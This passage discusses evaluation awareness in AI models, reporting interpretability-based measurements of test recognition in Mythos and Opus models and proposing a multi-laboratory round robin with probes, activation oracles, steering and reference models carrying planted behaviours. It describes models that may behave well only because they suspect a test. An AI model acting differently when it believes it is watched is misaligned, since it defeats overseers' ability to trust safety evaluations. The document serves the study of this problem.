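A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and tools that read activations might detect this. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with such tools review each test transcript, and a judge model scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's awareness of a test to something it chose to do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the share of transcripts that reached this score:

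| Model | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

These figures are compatible with AISI's 96% because the two organizations used different tests and counted different cases. AISI counted cases in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, while Anthropic counted those in which the readings linked the model's awareness to a decision.

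Internal readings can therefore help testers notice the problem, but they don't remove it, because the activations come from the same recognisable tests. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, a perfect tool will correctly find no harmful planning at that moment. That result wouldn't show what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test.

The 43% figure also has no ground truth to check it against. Test scenarios often contain unlikely coincidences or convenient temptations, and the tools may respond to those features of the text whether or not the model treats them as signs of a test. The judge may also see a connection between awareness and a choice where there is none. Running the same procedure on transcripts of ordinary use would provide only a partial null test, because some models say they are in a simulation even during real use.

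cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Comparing runs with and without signs of awareness wouldn't be enough, since the most tempting scenarios may also be the easiest to recognise. Researchers could instead write more and less recognisable versions of one scenario. They could also use steering to weaken the activations associated with suspecting a test, then rerun the model. A control would steer it by a random pattern of the same size, because any large change to the activations might alter its behaviour.

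Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Independent laboratories can reduce that uncertainty only if their tests differ in how easily a model can recognise them.

### What a real round robin would need

The participants would first need access to the same fixed version of a model. They can download it if it is openly available. If it is secret, the company could keep the weights and run programs that the laboratories send in, as long as the programs can record and change activations. AISI and Anthropic showed that confidential material need not prevent such work when they let a few researchers on each side read the unredacted transcripts of the July incident and gave a larger group redacted versions. The participants would also need the right to publish results that the company dislikes.

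Every tool would have to report something comparable. *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?*, an online essay, argues that a thermometer is useful because it gives a simple number that predicts what will happen, such as which of two touching objects will cool. On this view, training a network to imitate people's written explanations of another network is like training one to imitate people's reports of how hot things feel. One reader objected that human reports may be the most valid measure of a psychological attribute, and that may also be true of some properties of AI models. But organisers can't calculate the spread of results written as prose. An activation oracle would at least have to give a probability, with a stated uncertainty, for a question that everyone had agreed on.

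Each laboratory should also run every tool. If one uses only a probe and another only an oracle, nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the tool or the laboratory. In this invented example, both estimate the percentage of runs in which a model suspects a test:

| | Probe | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | 40% | 55% |
| Laboratory 2 | 44% | 59% |

The tools differ by 15 points and the laboratories by only 4, so the choice of tool matters more. The laboratories should train their own probes and oracles where they can, because exchanging finished ones would hide the variation that training introduces.

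The table doesn't show whether 40% or 59% is closer to the truth. To find out, the organisers would have to add reference models whose answers only they know. These should include models with a behaviour planted by several training recipes, models that went through similar training without acquiring it, and networks with random weights. The organisers would need new reference models for each round, since participants could tune their tools to the old ones.

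Reference models can't show how a natural model behaves outside tests. For that, the organisers would also need records of ordinary use, with private details removed. They would have to mix these records with test transcripts so that neither the laboratories nor their AI judges knew which was which. Companies hold most of the records, so outsiders can't run this part of the comparison without the companies' help.
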